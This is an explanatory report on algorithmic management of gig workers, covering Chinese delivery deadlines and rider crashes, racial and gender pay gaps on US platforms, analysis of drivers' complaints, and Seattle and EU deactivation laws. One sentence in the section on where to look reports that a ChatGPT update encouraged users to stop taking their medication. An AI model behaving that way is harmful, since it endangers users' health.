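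Customers sometimes saw an earlier delivery time than riders did. A Meituan rider called Xiao Lin discovered this when a customer complained that an order was late while the rider's phone still showed ten minutes left. Xiao Lin then rang Meituan every month for nearly four years. Each time, support staff told Xiao Lin to explain to customers that the time they saw was only an estimate.

### Shorter limits and impossible routes

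Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan station for three years, remembered three notices to speed up between 2016 and 2019. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. In October 2019 Zhu Dahe, an Ele.me rider in Beijing, saw the shortest limit for two kilometres fall from 32 minutes to 30. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

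A rider who has 38 minutes to deliver an order three kilometres away, enough time to walk it, may have little of that time left for riding after waiting at a slow restaurant and delivering several other orders. One rider in the Shanghai suburbs rode against the traffic on almost every order, which saved about five minutes each time. Another Shanghai rider estimated that obeying the traffic rules would halve the number of orders they could deliver in a day.

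The app's directions could be dangerous too. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had met nearly a hundred riders over four years, and many complained about routes. One had to ride seven kilometres on a route the app showed as five, and told her, "The system thinks we are helicopters, but we are not." Xiao Dao, a rider in Guizhou, had a screenshot of a Meituan route that went against traffic for nearly two kilometres.

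A video blogger who tried the job for less than a week found a likely reason. Meituan's navigation gave her walking directions, and pedestrians can go either way along a street. The shorter route also reduced the time allowed and, according to Xiao Dao, the fee. The Nation reported similar complaints about routes and shortened times from striking Meituan riders.

### The feedback loop

Sun thought that riders were helping to shorten their own deadlines. The process she described to *Renwu* works like this:

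1. The software sets a time limit for an order.
2. Riders who would otherwise be late speed, run red lights or ride against the traffic.
3. The app records a shorter trip.
4. The company's software learns from the recorded trips and predicts that similar deliveries will take less time.
5. The limit tightens, and riders have to take more risks to meet it.

Suppose a delivery takes 33 minutes on average if the rider obeys the law, and riders try to finish an ordinary trip eight minutes before the time limit in case the restaurant or the lift is slow. Suppose also that every month the software sets the new limit at the previous month's average plus five minutes.

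| Month | Time limit | Average recorded trip | Average lawful trip | Time saved by breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 min | 32 min | 33 min | 1 min |
| 2 | 37 min | 29 min | 33 min | 4 min |
| 3 | 34 min | 26 min | 33 min | 7 min |
| 4 | 31 min | 23 min | 33 min | 10 min |

By the fourth month, the limit is shorter than an average lawful trip. But riders still leave themselves eight minutes to spare, so about the same share of orders arrives late as in the first month. A manager looking at these records would see that deliveries had become nine minutes faster without being late more often. A rider who went back to obeying the law would usually be late, but would barely change the average delivery time. If one rider in 100 did so in month 4, the average would rise from 23 minutes to 23.1.

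In practice, delivery time limits couldn't keep falling at this rate, because scooter speeds and traffic set a minimum delivery time. The company could also stop the loop by calculating the limit from a legal route at a legal speed, so that speeding would no longer affect it.

Nobody outside the companies has checked whether their software worked this way. Deliveries can also get faster for harmless reasons. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better planning let four riders do the work of five. The notices that Jin received suggest that managers ordered some of the cuts themselves, and Sun said that programmers carried out decisions the platforms had made. The loop is therefore a plausible partial explanation for the cuts. Even if managers chose every new limit, records full of illegal shortcuts would have made the limits look achievable.

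### What the records left out

Chen and colleagues obtained data on 100,000 riders who worked in Beijing in late 2021 for one of the two big platforms. The typical full-time rider delivered 90–100% of orders on time, while crowdsourced riders were on time for only 50–60%. The measures the study lists include orders, hours, distance and punctuality, but not crashes or traffic offences. The data therefore showed that crowdsourced riders were often late, but not how safely any of the riders rode.

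Riders also covered up accidents at their own expense. Zhu once crashed while avoiding a bicycle and spilled a meal worth about 80 yuan. Worried about being late, he asked the customer to cancel and paid for the food himself. Ele.me's records would presumably show a cancelled order. Wang Bing, a rider in Gansu, carried a spare bottle of cola to refill cups that spilled when he fell.

Some riders tapped "delivered" while still waiting for a lift, which made the recorded trip shorter than the real one. A customer's complaint about this could cost a Meituan rider 500 yuan. In several cities, police officers who stopped riders for traffic offences sometimes delivered the food themselves and asked the customer for a five-star review.

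People at the stations knew about the danger. One Meituan manager showed more than 300 riders a video of scooter crashes, told them he knew riding against traffic was unavoidable, and asked them to watch the road. Meituan's app also interrupted riders with safety videos. A Dou, a rider in Hunan, had to stop at the roadside to watch one during a busy period, and a speeding bicycle hit him and sprained his ankle.

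### How many accidents?

Lai's article cites police figures from several cities.

| City | Period | Riders injured or killed |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | First half of 2017 | One every 2.5 days |
| Shenzhen | Three months of 2017 | 12 |
| Chengdu | Seven months of 2018 | 155, in 196 accidents |

The article gives the Chengdu average as one rider a day, but 155 in seven months is closer to two every three days. The Shanghai figure implies about 72 riders in six months. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) gives 9 deaths and 134 injuries in Shanghai for all of 2017, but that total also covers accidents involving parcel couriers and may include other road users.

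None of these sources gives the number of riders or deliveries, so we can't tell from the figures whether each delivery became more dangerous as the time limits became shorter. The figures also leave out crashes that riders never reported.

Sun had no doubt that shorter time limits were the most important cause of the rise in accidents. Later research supports a link but can't rank the causes. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 sources, including a Hangzhou study in which riders took risks they knew were high, largely because of income pressure and strict deadlines. But most of the studies surveyed riders only once and relied on their own reports, and Xu and colleagues call for research that follows riders over time.

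Payment per order is another likely cause. *数字泰勒主义"影响下的外卖平台"计件工资制"研究*, a study of piece rates on Chinese delivery platforms, argues that the pay system is key to understanding why riders go so fast and take such risks. Riders who finish sooner can take another order, so they have a reason to hurry even without fines for lateness.

### The companies' answers and the 2021 guidance

Both companies responded quickly to the article. The next day, Meituan announced that it would give riders eight minutes of flexible time, and extend time limits or stop taking orders in bad weather. Riders pointed out that this didn't fix the routes. Ele.me offered customers a button to agree to wait five or ten minutes longer, and critics accused it of shifting its responsibility to customers, as 21世纪学生英文报's *Lightening the load* (2020) also reports.

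Riders who organised took a much greater risk. In February 2021, Chen Guojiang, who led an alliance of several thousand riders, published a video accusing Ele.me of withholding promised holiday bonuses. Ele.me apologised. About a week later, police detained Chen, who then faced a charge of "picking quarrels", according to SupChina's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* (2021). His complaint was about pay, but his arrest would have discouraged anyone thinking of collecting riders' reports about deadlines.

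In July 2021 seven national bodies, including the market regulator and the official trade union federation, issued guidance on food delivery. They told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm", to set targets such as on-time rates by "taking the middle", and to relax delivery times appropriately. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022 and required companies that schedule workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest.

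Taking the middle would have helped riders whose targets came from the fastest trips. It might not have broken the feedback loop, because the limit in the invented example already comes from an average. If most riders are breaking the rules, the middle trip is also too fast.

Official guidance also had uneven effects. Zhao (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, reports that companies mostly made changes through their own pilots, with no common standard or regular monitoring, and that progress differed between platforms and cities. Meituan began a pilot that dropped late fines for full-time riders in 2022, but started one for crowdsourced riders only in December 2024, in Quanzhou.

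### Points instead of fines

On 26 November 2026 the official All-China Federation of Trade Unions announced that 18 large platforms had signed agreements, covering more than 25 million workers, on work rules and algorithms. Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale had ended deductions for late delivery. The agreements require companies to publish their rules for assigning and pricing work, and give people more of the decisions about fault that software had been making.

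Meituan riders no longer lose half the fee for a late order, but they do lose points under a new system that resembles penalty points on a driving licence. They gain points for punctuality, and riders with too few must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. A rider may lose more from a suspension than from a single fine. Taobao Flash Sale also uses points, and pays extra to riders who score well.

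In some pilot cities, after fines for late deliveries were dropped, the share of late orders rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to 甬派's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). If these figures are right, the fines had done little for punctuality. The article doesn't name the cities, and it gives no accident numbers that would show whether riding became safer. One rider it quotes, Luo Jiankang, no longer panicked at red lights. Another, Huang Lixiang, was usually on time anyway and would have preferred an extra five or ten minutes per delivery.

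Platforms allow for red lights in two ways, which could affect the loop differently. Meituan adds time based on the average wait at each junction, according to Yun Fei's *美团推进算法治理优化* (2026). A rider who runs the light gets that extra time too. A system launched in parts of Suzhou in late July 2026 instead records how long each rider waits and adds that time back. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) quotes a Suzhou rider who says riders no longer need to run red lights. The Suzhou method gives riders a better reason to stop, although waiting still leaves them less time for other paid orders. The platforms have promised to try it in parts of Beijing.

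Meituan has also changed other rules that riders complained about. It forces riders to log off after 12 hours of delivery work, and says that changes at some restaurants have cut waiting time per order by 18%. In 2025 it paid 70 million yuan in nearly 1.28 million safe-riding bonuses, an average of about 55 yuan each. It has published explanations of its algorithms 11 times, and platforms have begun showing customers a delivery window instead of an exact time. These changes are useful, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the company and state media.

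It is unclear when the fines ended. Yun Fei reports that Meituan's scheme covered the whole country in 2025, while 甬派 says it did so only recently. Full-time riders also work through separate stations, which could impose their own penalties. The union federation plans to extend the agreements to branches and partner companies and to monitor whether everyone keeps to them.

### The three dates

Xiao Lin began calling Meituan about the conflicting delivery times around 2016, the earliest complaint with an approximate date. The *Renwu* article of 8 September 2020 was the first outside confirmation of the wider problem, although in 2017 Shanghai's police had counted injured riders and Sun had begun her research. Nobody has yet confirmed the feedback loop from the companies' own software.

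Meituan announced its first recorded change on 9 September 2020, the day after the article came out, but ending the fines took at least another five years.

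## What workers' reports miss or get wrong

Riders in China knew about a danger that their companies' records hid. On other platforms, company records have contained evidence of a harm that no worker could have spotted from a single account. Workers have also blamed software for things it may not have done.

### Seven stars in 100 jobs

Workers can see when their own pay falls, but they can't tell whether they earn less than similar workers of another race without knowing what those workers earn. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, point out that people may not know whether a bad experience with a system was unfair until they can compare it with other people's experiences.

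In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and colleagues found racial gaps in ratings and pay on a home-services platform. They used the platform's records of 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 customer ratings in the United States and Canada, according to *Thumbs Up*, an article from Rice Business, Jun's business school. Customers gave white workers an average of 4.79 stars out of five and non-white workers 4.72. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

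The racial gap of 0.07 in average ratings comes to seven stars over 100 jobs, and two customers who give one star instead of five take away eight. About 85% of customers gave five stars, and at that rate luck alone would typically move a worker's average over 100 jobs up or down by roughly 0.07. So a worker with an average of 4.72 couldn't tell whether it reflected prejudice or chance.

The platform then replaced the star ratings with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. White workers got a thumbs up 95.9% of the time and non-white workers 95.4%, and the income gap disappeared. Rice Business specifies that this was true for new workers. Long-serving workers may have kept their old averages.

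Everyone switched from stars to thumbs at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. But the researchers also ran online experiments, which they describe in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. On the five-star scale, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. The thumbs scale reduced this effect, and so did telling participants using stars to consider only whether the work was good or bad. A reasonable explanation seems to be that a customer who takes off one star may still consider four a good rating, while the platform treats it as a poor one.

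The study covered only men, so women's ratings may follow a different pattern. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale also hides real differences in quality, although stars showed few of them when most customers gave five. The researchers mention no complaints from workers, and because the platform didn't announce the change, the workers who gained from it may never have known they had been losing money.

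### The driver who suspected it

In 2015, Uber closed the account of Thomas Liu, a driver in the San Diego area, when his average rating fell below 4.6. Liu, who is Asian, comes from Hawaii and speaks with a slight accent, sued in 2020 on behalf of non-white drivers. He argued that passengers' prejudice lowered drivers' ratings and that Uber then dismissed people based on those ratings.

*Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes how Liu, a driver, noticed that some riders cancelled after they could see his picture and that some passengers asked in an unfriendly way where he was from. The court answered that riders who cancelled couldn't have rated him, since passengers rate drivers after a trip, and that a few unfriendly questions didn't show enough prejudice to lower his average rating.

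Liu's lawyers tried to make the comparison he couldn't. They emailed about 20,000 Uber drivers they represented and asked whether, if Uber had deactivated them, low ratings were the reason. About a fifth answered. Among white respondents, 17.4% said yes, compared with 24.6% of Asian and 24.1% of Black respondents.

The survey question compared the wrong groups. Liu needed to know what share of all Black drivers and all white drivers had lost their accounts over ratings, but the survey asked deactivated drivers why they had been deactivated. The trial judge used a hypothetical example to show how this could mislead.

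| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Deactivated over ratings | 5 | 5 |
| Deactivated for other reasons | 15 | 5 |
| Share of all drivers deactivated over ratings | 5% | 5% |
| Share of deactivated drivers who would answer yes | 25% | 50% |

Even if ratings harmed both groups equally, the survey could make Black drivers look twice as badly affected. Many respondents had also misunderstood the question. When the lawyers wrote again to those who had answered no, more than half of those who replied said Uber had never deactivated them. In *Liu v. Uber Technologies Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2022), the judge called the survey "essentially meaningless" but gave Liu a chance to produce a better one. Liu appealed instead and lost in June 2024.

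Liu may still have been right. The *Nature* study makes his theory more plausible, although it concerns a different company and a gap in pay instead of dismissals. Liu was working from about 4,000 replies to a badly worded email, without Uber's records of every driver's ratings and deactivations.

### The gender gap in Uber drivers' pay

Company records can also challenge the most obvious explanation for a pay gap. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) used records from more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found a gap of about 7% between men's and women's hourly earnings. For a driver making $20 an hour, that is $1.40, which is easy to miss when earnings change with the hour and the weather.

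Cook and colleagues attributed the whole gap to three causes:

- **Experience** explained a third. Drivers earn more as they learn the job, and the average man had been driving for Uber longer.
- **Speed** explained half. Men drove 2.2% faster.
- **Location** explained the rest. Men drove more in areas with higher surge prices and shorter waits.

None of these requires the software to know whether a driver is a man or a woman. A woman who compared earnings with male colleagues might have noticed the gap and suspected that the app paid women less because of their sex. According to this study, she would have been wrong about the cause.

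The gap can still be harmful even when its causes are known. The published abstract refers to drivers' "preferences and constraints", which are hard to tell apart in the records. The records show where women drive but not why. One driver interviewed for *Rideshare Transparency* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) gave a possible reason. She was hesitant, "as a woman", to accept trips in some neighbourhoods late at night, though she didn't cancel them because she feared damaging her rating. Nobody could have analysed the gap this way without Uber's records, but the company benefits from a finding that its software doesn't discriminate, and it publishes a summary of the study on its website.

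### Theories about who gets the jobs

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues collected several of drivers' many theories about how apps assign work from Reddit. One driver thought that people who accept most requests, rarely cancel and get five stars receive more lucrative rides. Others believed that the apps favour newcomers. Another was sure that logging off to drive for a competitor put a driver at the back of the queue, and another had read that Lyft pairs drivers and passengers who have given each other five stars.

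These theories could all be true in different places or years. To test the first one, a driver would have to compare offers with another driver who was in the same place at the same time and had a similar record but a lower acceptance rate. Even the Oxford audit couldn't settle whether refusing jobs led to fewer offers.

Two campaign groups, PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, surveyed drivers who had declined low-fare rides. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 73% said that the app then offered them fewer rides or kept offering only low-fare ones. This doesn't settle whether the app penalizes refusals, because drivers could also keep getting low-fare offers if most fares were low that night. A useful comparison would include drivers who had accepted low-fare rides, since they may have been offered more of the same.

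Workers have better evidence for some of their theories. One driver in *Rideshare Transparency* showed the researchers two Uber rate cards for pickups on either side of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey. The rate was $1.23 a mile and $0.21 a minute east of the road, and $0.70 a mile and $0.18 a minute west of it. At these rates, a ten-mile, 20-minute trip would pay $16.50 from the east side and $10.60 from the west, even if the pickups were less than a mile apart.

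The researchers present this as evidence of algorithmic wage discrimination. It shows different pay for very similar work, but because the rates depend on location, it can't show that Uber offers two people different pay for the same trip. Another driver in the study described this happening, with two phones showing different rates for the same distance. Dated screenshots from both phones could have supported that claim if the phones were in the same place at the same moment.

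In India, workers interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) mostly thought that people made the decisions and the app carried them out. Some pictured "a team in Bangalore". They couldn't check this, but it is at least partly right, since managers at the beauty platform in Mumbai chose a higher minimum rating and blamed the machine. The evidence is weaker for some workers' belief that the app gave more work and higher payouts to those who worked longer hours, because anyone who works longer will normally receive more orders and earn more, whatever the software does. During a strike in Delhi, quick-commerce workers, who deliver groceries within minutes, said new hires earned more than they did for the same work. They could check that claim by comparing payouts.

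*Algorithm Aversion* is one of the few studies that use a platform's own data to examine drivers' distrust. A large ride-hailing company introduced a tool that recommended where drivers should go, and many drivers ignored it. The study attributes this to drivers' own earlier experience and to herding, or copying other drivers.

Herding, where workers adopt each other's theories, makes complaint counts unreliable. If 50 drivers on a forum hold the same theory because one of them posted it, the forum contains only one independent observation. But the drivers who ignored the tool weren't necessarily mistaken. According to the study, software built to improve the whole system can clash with the interests of the people using it, so a recommendation could be good for drivers as a group and bad for the one who follows it.

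### What a count of complaints can show

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues made the largest attempt to count drivers' complaints. They downloaded what people had written on the main Reddit forums for Uber and Lyft drivers from 2019 to 2022 and dropped the shortest tenth, which left 65,377 posts and 1,392,776 comments. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then sorted the text in four steps:

1. It picked out concerns about the apps' software.
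2. It assigned each concern to a theme: transparency, predictability, safety, fairness or other.
3. It identified the five most common concerns within each theme.
4. It labelled every concern with one of those five, or as "other".

The researchers then selected 31,340 complaints about missing or misleading information and grouped them by subject.

| Subject | Complaints | Most common complaint |
|---|---|---|
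| Promotions | 11,490 | Bonuses are hard to understand or qualify for (6,679) |
| Fares | 9,083 | Nobody knows how the app calculates them (7,202) |
| Job assignment | 7,221 | It is unclear how software assigns rides and sets earnings (2,765) |
| Routes | 3,546 | Long pickups and waits pay too little (1,429) |

The model made a fair number of mistakes. In a sample that two researchers also read, it picked out 78% of the concerns they found. Only 55% of all the concerns it picked out were among theirs. Its later labels matched the human labels 74% and 82% of the time. The researchers expected the more precise later steps to remove many of the false concerns from the first step.

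Researchers studied drivers' Reddit posts and interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the north-eastern United States for about an hour and a half each, asking them to mark up printed screenshots of the Uber app. They conclude that the posts confirm what the interviewees said, but the two sources weren't independent. The screenshots came from the same two forums as the posts, the researchers advertised for interviewees there, and they used themes from the interviews to sort the posts. The agreement shows that the nine weren't unusual among drivers who discuss their work online. A survey of randomly chosen drivers would have been a much stronger test.

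The counts also don't measure how many drivers have a problem. For example, the 856 complaints about unpaid waiting during stops or extra tasks make up 14% of one category of complaints in *QuaLLM* (2024), the paper on the sorting method, but 3% of all the complaints about transparency in *Rideshare Transparency*. They are about 0.06% of everything in the collection. To work out the share of drivers affected, the researchers would have needed to know how many people had the same experience and didn't post about it.

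How often workers report a harm is also a poor guide to how serious it is. Complaints about confusing bonuses were seven times as common as those about the dangers of multitasking at the wheel and being sent to unsafe areas (909), though a crash is presumably worse for a driver than a lost bonus.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues worked out the conditions under which complaints do show, though, that one group suffers more than another. Suppose that migrants make up 20% of a platform's drivers but send 35% of the complaints about blocked accounts, which is 1.75 times their share. The platform could be blocking them more often, or they could just complain more readily. If migrants send at most 1.25 times as many complaints per block as the average driver, their risk of a block must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they might complain twice as readily, that minimum falls to 0.875,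 and the complaints no longer show that they are worse off.

In tests on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where researchers already knew which groups fared worse, the method identified those groups from a fraction of the original data. But it needs two facts that the complaints don't contain: each group's share of all drivers, which Liu's survey also lacked, and how readily each group complains, which has to be estimated or assumed.

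### Who is missing

Underreporting can also hide a harm. If migrants made up 20% of drivers but were half as likely as other drivers to report a block, they would send 20% of the complaints even if they faced twice the risk of being blocked.

English-language forums probably under-represent immigrant drivers. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues warn that their data could leave out immigrants who don't speak English, a significant part of the workforce, and that forum users may be more opinionated, more comfortable with technology and more often male than other drivers. In the Californian survey by Rideshare Drivers United, drivers who spoke no English had the highest rate of lost accounts, so the drivers with the most to report may have been the least likely to post on Reddit.

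Workers who have left a platform are also hard to find. Eight of the nine drivers interviewed for *Rideshare Transparency* had at least four years' experience. Drivers who quit after a bad month had little reason to stay on the forums, and since earnings rise with experience, they probably earned less than those who remained. Company records still include former drivers' trips.

Couriers who work on somebody else's account, for example because they lack the papers to open their own, may be missing from every source. Complaining to the platform would reveal the arrangement and could end it, and a data access request would normally have to come from the account holder. Face checks like the one that locked out Pa Edrissa Manjang exist to catch these couriers, so they have good reason to avoid attention. The company's records would wrongly credit their work to the account holder, and the platform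 may have no record of any share of the pay that person keeps.

### Where to look

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that partial reports are useful because they can reveal "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to test for. In April 2025, people complained online that an update to ChatGPT had made it encourage users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, without needing to know what percentage of conversations had gone wrong.

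One proposed model for a better system is the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. A report there doesn't prove that a vaccine caused anything. But when reports of a condition after a particular vaccine rise above the usual level, as they did for heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, officials investigate the possible link. Workers' reports have served the same purpose on platforms. Drivers in the Oxford workshop told the researchers what to test, and the records supported the drivers' suspicion about longer waits. On Mechanical Turk, nobody had checked the volunteers who reviewed clients, but their reviews predicted which clients paid better.

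Workers' reports work best for harms that people feel strongly enough to describe. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that social media favours problems that affect many users and make a good post. A rating gap of 0.07 stars would not have attracted such attention, so someone has to look for such gaps in the company's records even when nobody complains.

Liu's case was also a dispute over how much evidence a worker should need before anyone looks into a complaint. In July 2024 the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, told the appeals court that it had required too much. The agency argued that a worker who sues has to state only facts from which a court could reasonably infer discrimination, and that the judges had wrongly demanded data showing a significant racial disparity. The court had a reason to be strict, because the survey was flawed. But under its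 approach, a driver has to show a difference between groups before being able to ask the company for the records that could reveal it.

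## Legal routes for workers' complaints: Seattle and the European Union

Thomas Liu lost his case, but he got further than most workers with a grievance. He knew why Uber had closed his account, could no longer lose it by complaining, and had lawyers. Many platform workers have none of these advantages and never make a formal complaint. Seattle and the European Union have passed laws to make complaining safer and more useful.

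### Why workers stay silent

For the Indian study *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, researchers interviewed 16 workers and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates. One of those 21 said that platforms sometimes deactivate workers without explanation, and in some cases had done so after workers complained or joined protests. The account is second-hand and names no platform, so it can't show how common such deactivations are, but a courier who hears about one may decide not to risk complaining or protesting. Managers often ran the WhatsApp groups that workers used, and could remove anyone who complained.

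Fear can also keep workers from refusing or reporting unsafe work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026) describes drivers in a dozen countries who accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. A University of Washington study that included focus groups with 16 Seattle drivers concluded that anxiety about deactivation led drivers to underreport unsafe conditions.

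Workers who want to complain may have no person to complain to. The Indian workers said chat support helped during deliveries, such as when they couldn't reach a customer, but helped much less with pay disputes and blocked accounts. Before the pandemic, they could take problems to the company's local staff. Platforms then cut many of those jobs and left workers with chatbots. One worker said a former platform's chatbot "does not listen to or understand our issues".

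Workers may also not know what they are accused of, or the reason may make little sense. Gregory Hardin, an Uber driver in Illinois, lost his account in 2026, two weeks after buying a new phone. He told Walk-Morris (2026), in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, that Uber had flagged the account because he had logged in on another device.

### Seattle's deactivation ordinance

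Seattle's ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers app-based workers such as food couriers and Instacart shoppers, but not ride-hailing drivers. A worker qualifies if at least a quarter of their work in the past 180 days was in Seattle, or if the incident behind the block happened there. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* and the office's *Notice of Rights* describe the procedure:

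1. The company gives workers a written policy saying what can lead to deactivation. The rules must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations.
2. It gives 14 days' notice before most deactivations, along with the reason, the specific incident and all the records it considered.
3. The worker has 90 days to challenge the decision through the company's own process. Someone with the authority to restore the account must certify the company's answer.
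4. Once the company has answered, or 14 days after the challenge if it hasn't, the worker can sue.

A company can skip the notice period for what the ordinance calls egregious misconduct, such as endangering or harassing a customer. It can't deactivate anyone solely because of their average customer rating. That rule would have prohibited a closure like Liu's if it had covered ride-hailing drivers and applied where he worked.

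The ordinance also bans retaliation. Until 31 May 2027, the office may investigate only whether a company followed the procedure, not whether it had a good reason for deactivating a worker. If the company followed the procedure, a courier who was falsely accused therefore has to sue. After that date, according to the office's leaflet *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, a company will have to show that the worker more likely than not broke its policy, that it applies the policy consistently and that the penalty is proportionate.

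In March 2026 the office published its first results in *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber and Instacart*. Since January 2025, 249 workers had asked about the law, staff had helped more than 30 get their accounts back, and companies had rerun the process correctly in more than 20 cases. The numbers are small for a large city, but they leave out workers who challenged a company without contacting the office. Since July 2025, companies have also had to send data to the city every quarter, which may eventually give a fuller picture.

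The process can be slow. The Fair Work Center's *He Chose to Use Sick Time to Care for His Family* describes Yelkal, a DoorDash worker who lost his account after taking sick leave to look after his family. The centre, which represented him, says DoorDash resisted handing over even basic data about his deliveries. He got the account back almost a year later, after a complaint to the city.

### The companies' challenge

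Uber and Instacart sued shortly before the ordinance took effect. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the companies argued that the government had no right to compel speech by making them give workers a written policy, and that the phrase "reasonably related" was unconstitutionally vague. They didn't challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations.

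The court rejected both arguments on 4 March 2026. The majority held that the ordinance regulates the closing of accounts, not speech, and that it would survive even as a regulation of commercial speech. Judge Mark Bennett agreed that the wording was clear enough, but thought a law requiring companies to draft and publish a policy does compel speech. He would have sent the case back to the lower court.

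The judges only upheld a refusal to suspend Seattle's law while the case continues, though the city celebrated a "major victory". Uber and Instacart asked the court to reconsider, and Seattle opposed the request (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*). Elsewhere, a federal judge has blocked a local ordinance that would stop Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without notice or an investigation. Unions have asked an appeals court to revive the ordinance, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

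Uber also objects on practical grounds. It told Legal Newsline that the ban on deactivating couriers over ratings alone keeps problematic ones on the app for longer and has affected thousands of orders. Some customers have probably had worse service as a result. But thousands of orders could be a tiny share of all deliveries in Seattle, and Uber can still act on specific incidents.

### How many drivers win their appeals?

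Ride-hailing drivers in Washington State have a separate appeal system. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* explains that a union, Drivers Union, represents drivers whom a company has blocked for three days or more. The company must state in writing the reason, the policy the driver broke and, if the block is temporary, when it will end. Drivers can't use this appeal if the company accuses them of assault, harassment, discrimination or deliberate fraud. The fraud exclusion would have applied to the drivers who won in Amsterdam.

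The system replaced the earlier Seattle one that the University of Washington study examined. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back. Over half of the 1,420 cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy of a document instead of the original. Lyft called the study's method flawed because the researchers looked only at cases that went through the centre.

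| | Who is counted | Reinstated |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | More than 30,000 drivers removed from the apps | Fewer than 4% |
| Seattle drivers, July 2021 to January 2023 | Drivers whom the union helped | About 80% |
| Washington State drivers, year to October 2025 | Drivers whom the union helped | Nearly 2,000, out of an unknown number |
| Seattle app-based workers, January 2025 to March 2026 | 249 people who asked the city about the law | More than 30 |

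The difference between the Chicago figure, which Walk-Morris took from city data, and Seattle's 80% could come largely from how many removed drivers appeal with help. If only one removed driver in 20 got help with an appeal, and 80% of those won, 4% of all removed drivers would return. The two cities' drivers may also have lost their accounts for different reasons.

The Washington State figure comes from the union, in The Stand's *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025). Without the number of appeals, it doesn't show the success rate, but it suggests that the union helps far more people than Seattle's office. This is probably because the union represents drivers across the whole state and takes on their cases itself.

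In the earlier Seattle system, even drivers who got back on the app had been off it for a median of 111 days. One driver, Anwar Abdella, told Yoon-Hendricks that a drunk passenger had attacked him. The police found him not at fault, but he was locked out of Uber for about 11 months.

### One blocked courier under the EU Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further than the American laws because it regulates the software as well as the blocking of workers' accounts. Ana, a hypothetical courier, works in a country that has written the Directive into national law. The software flags her as possibly faking her location, when her phone had actually lost its signal between tall buildings.

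By Ana's first working day, the platform must tell her in plain language which automated systems affect her, what they monitor, the main factors in their decisions and how much each factor counts. By then, it must also tell her the grounds for suspending an account.

The software can flag a worker, but only a human can decide to suspend her. The platform needs enough people with the training and authority to overrule the software, and it may not punish them for doing so. A reviewer who just approves every flag, as the Amsterdam judges suspected Uber's reviewers of doing, would not meet this standard.

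Ana must receive written reasons by the day the block takes effect, and the platform must name a contact person with whom she can discuss them. If she asks for a review, it has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the block violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software, which could help couriers who never complained. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, Amazon restored individual accounts but never changed the rejection rule.

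While Ana waits, she can take the data she generated, including her ratings, to another platform for free. That platform doesn't have to count her ratings, so the right may help a union that wants to study many couriers' records more than it helps her find work.

Ana can ask other couriers whether the software has wrongly flagged them, using a private channel that the platform must provide and may not monitor. Worker representatives can request the review for her and get detailed information about the systems. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate with them how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. This evaluation could reveal a gap like the one between white and non-white workers' ratings in the *Nature* study. But the Directive forbids platforms to infer workers' ethnic origin from their data, which could make racial gaps harder to detect.

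If the platform restores Ana's account and blocks it again a month later, she can demand its reasons in writing. If she shows a court facts suggesting that it was punishing her for the complaint, the platform has to prove that it had another reason, a protection Liu did not have.

### Who is covered

The Directive applies to platforms that organise work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules on automated systems generally cover self-employed people as well as employees. It also presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform controls and directs them, unless the company proves otherwise.

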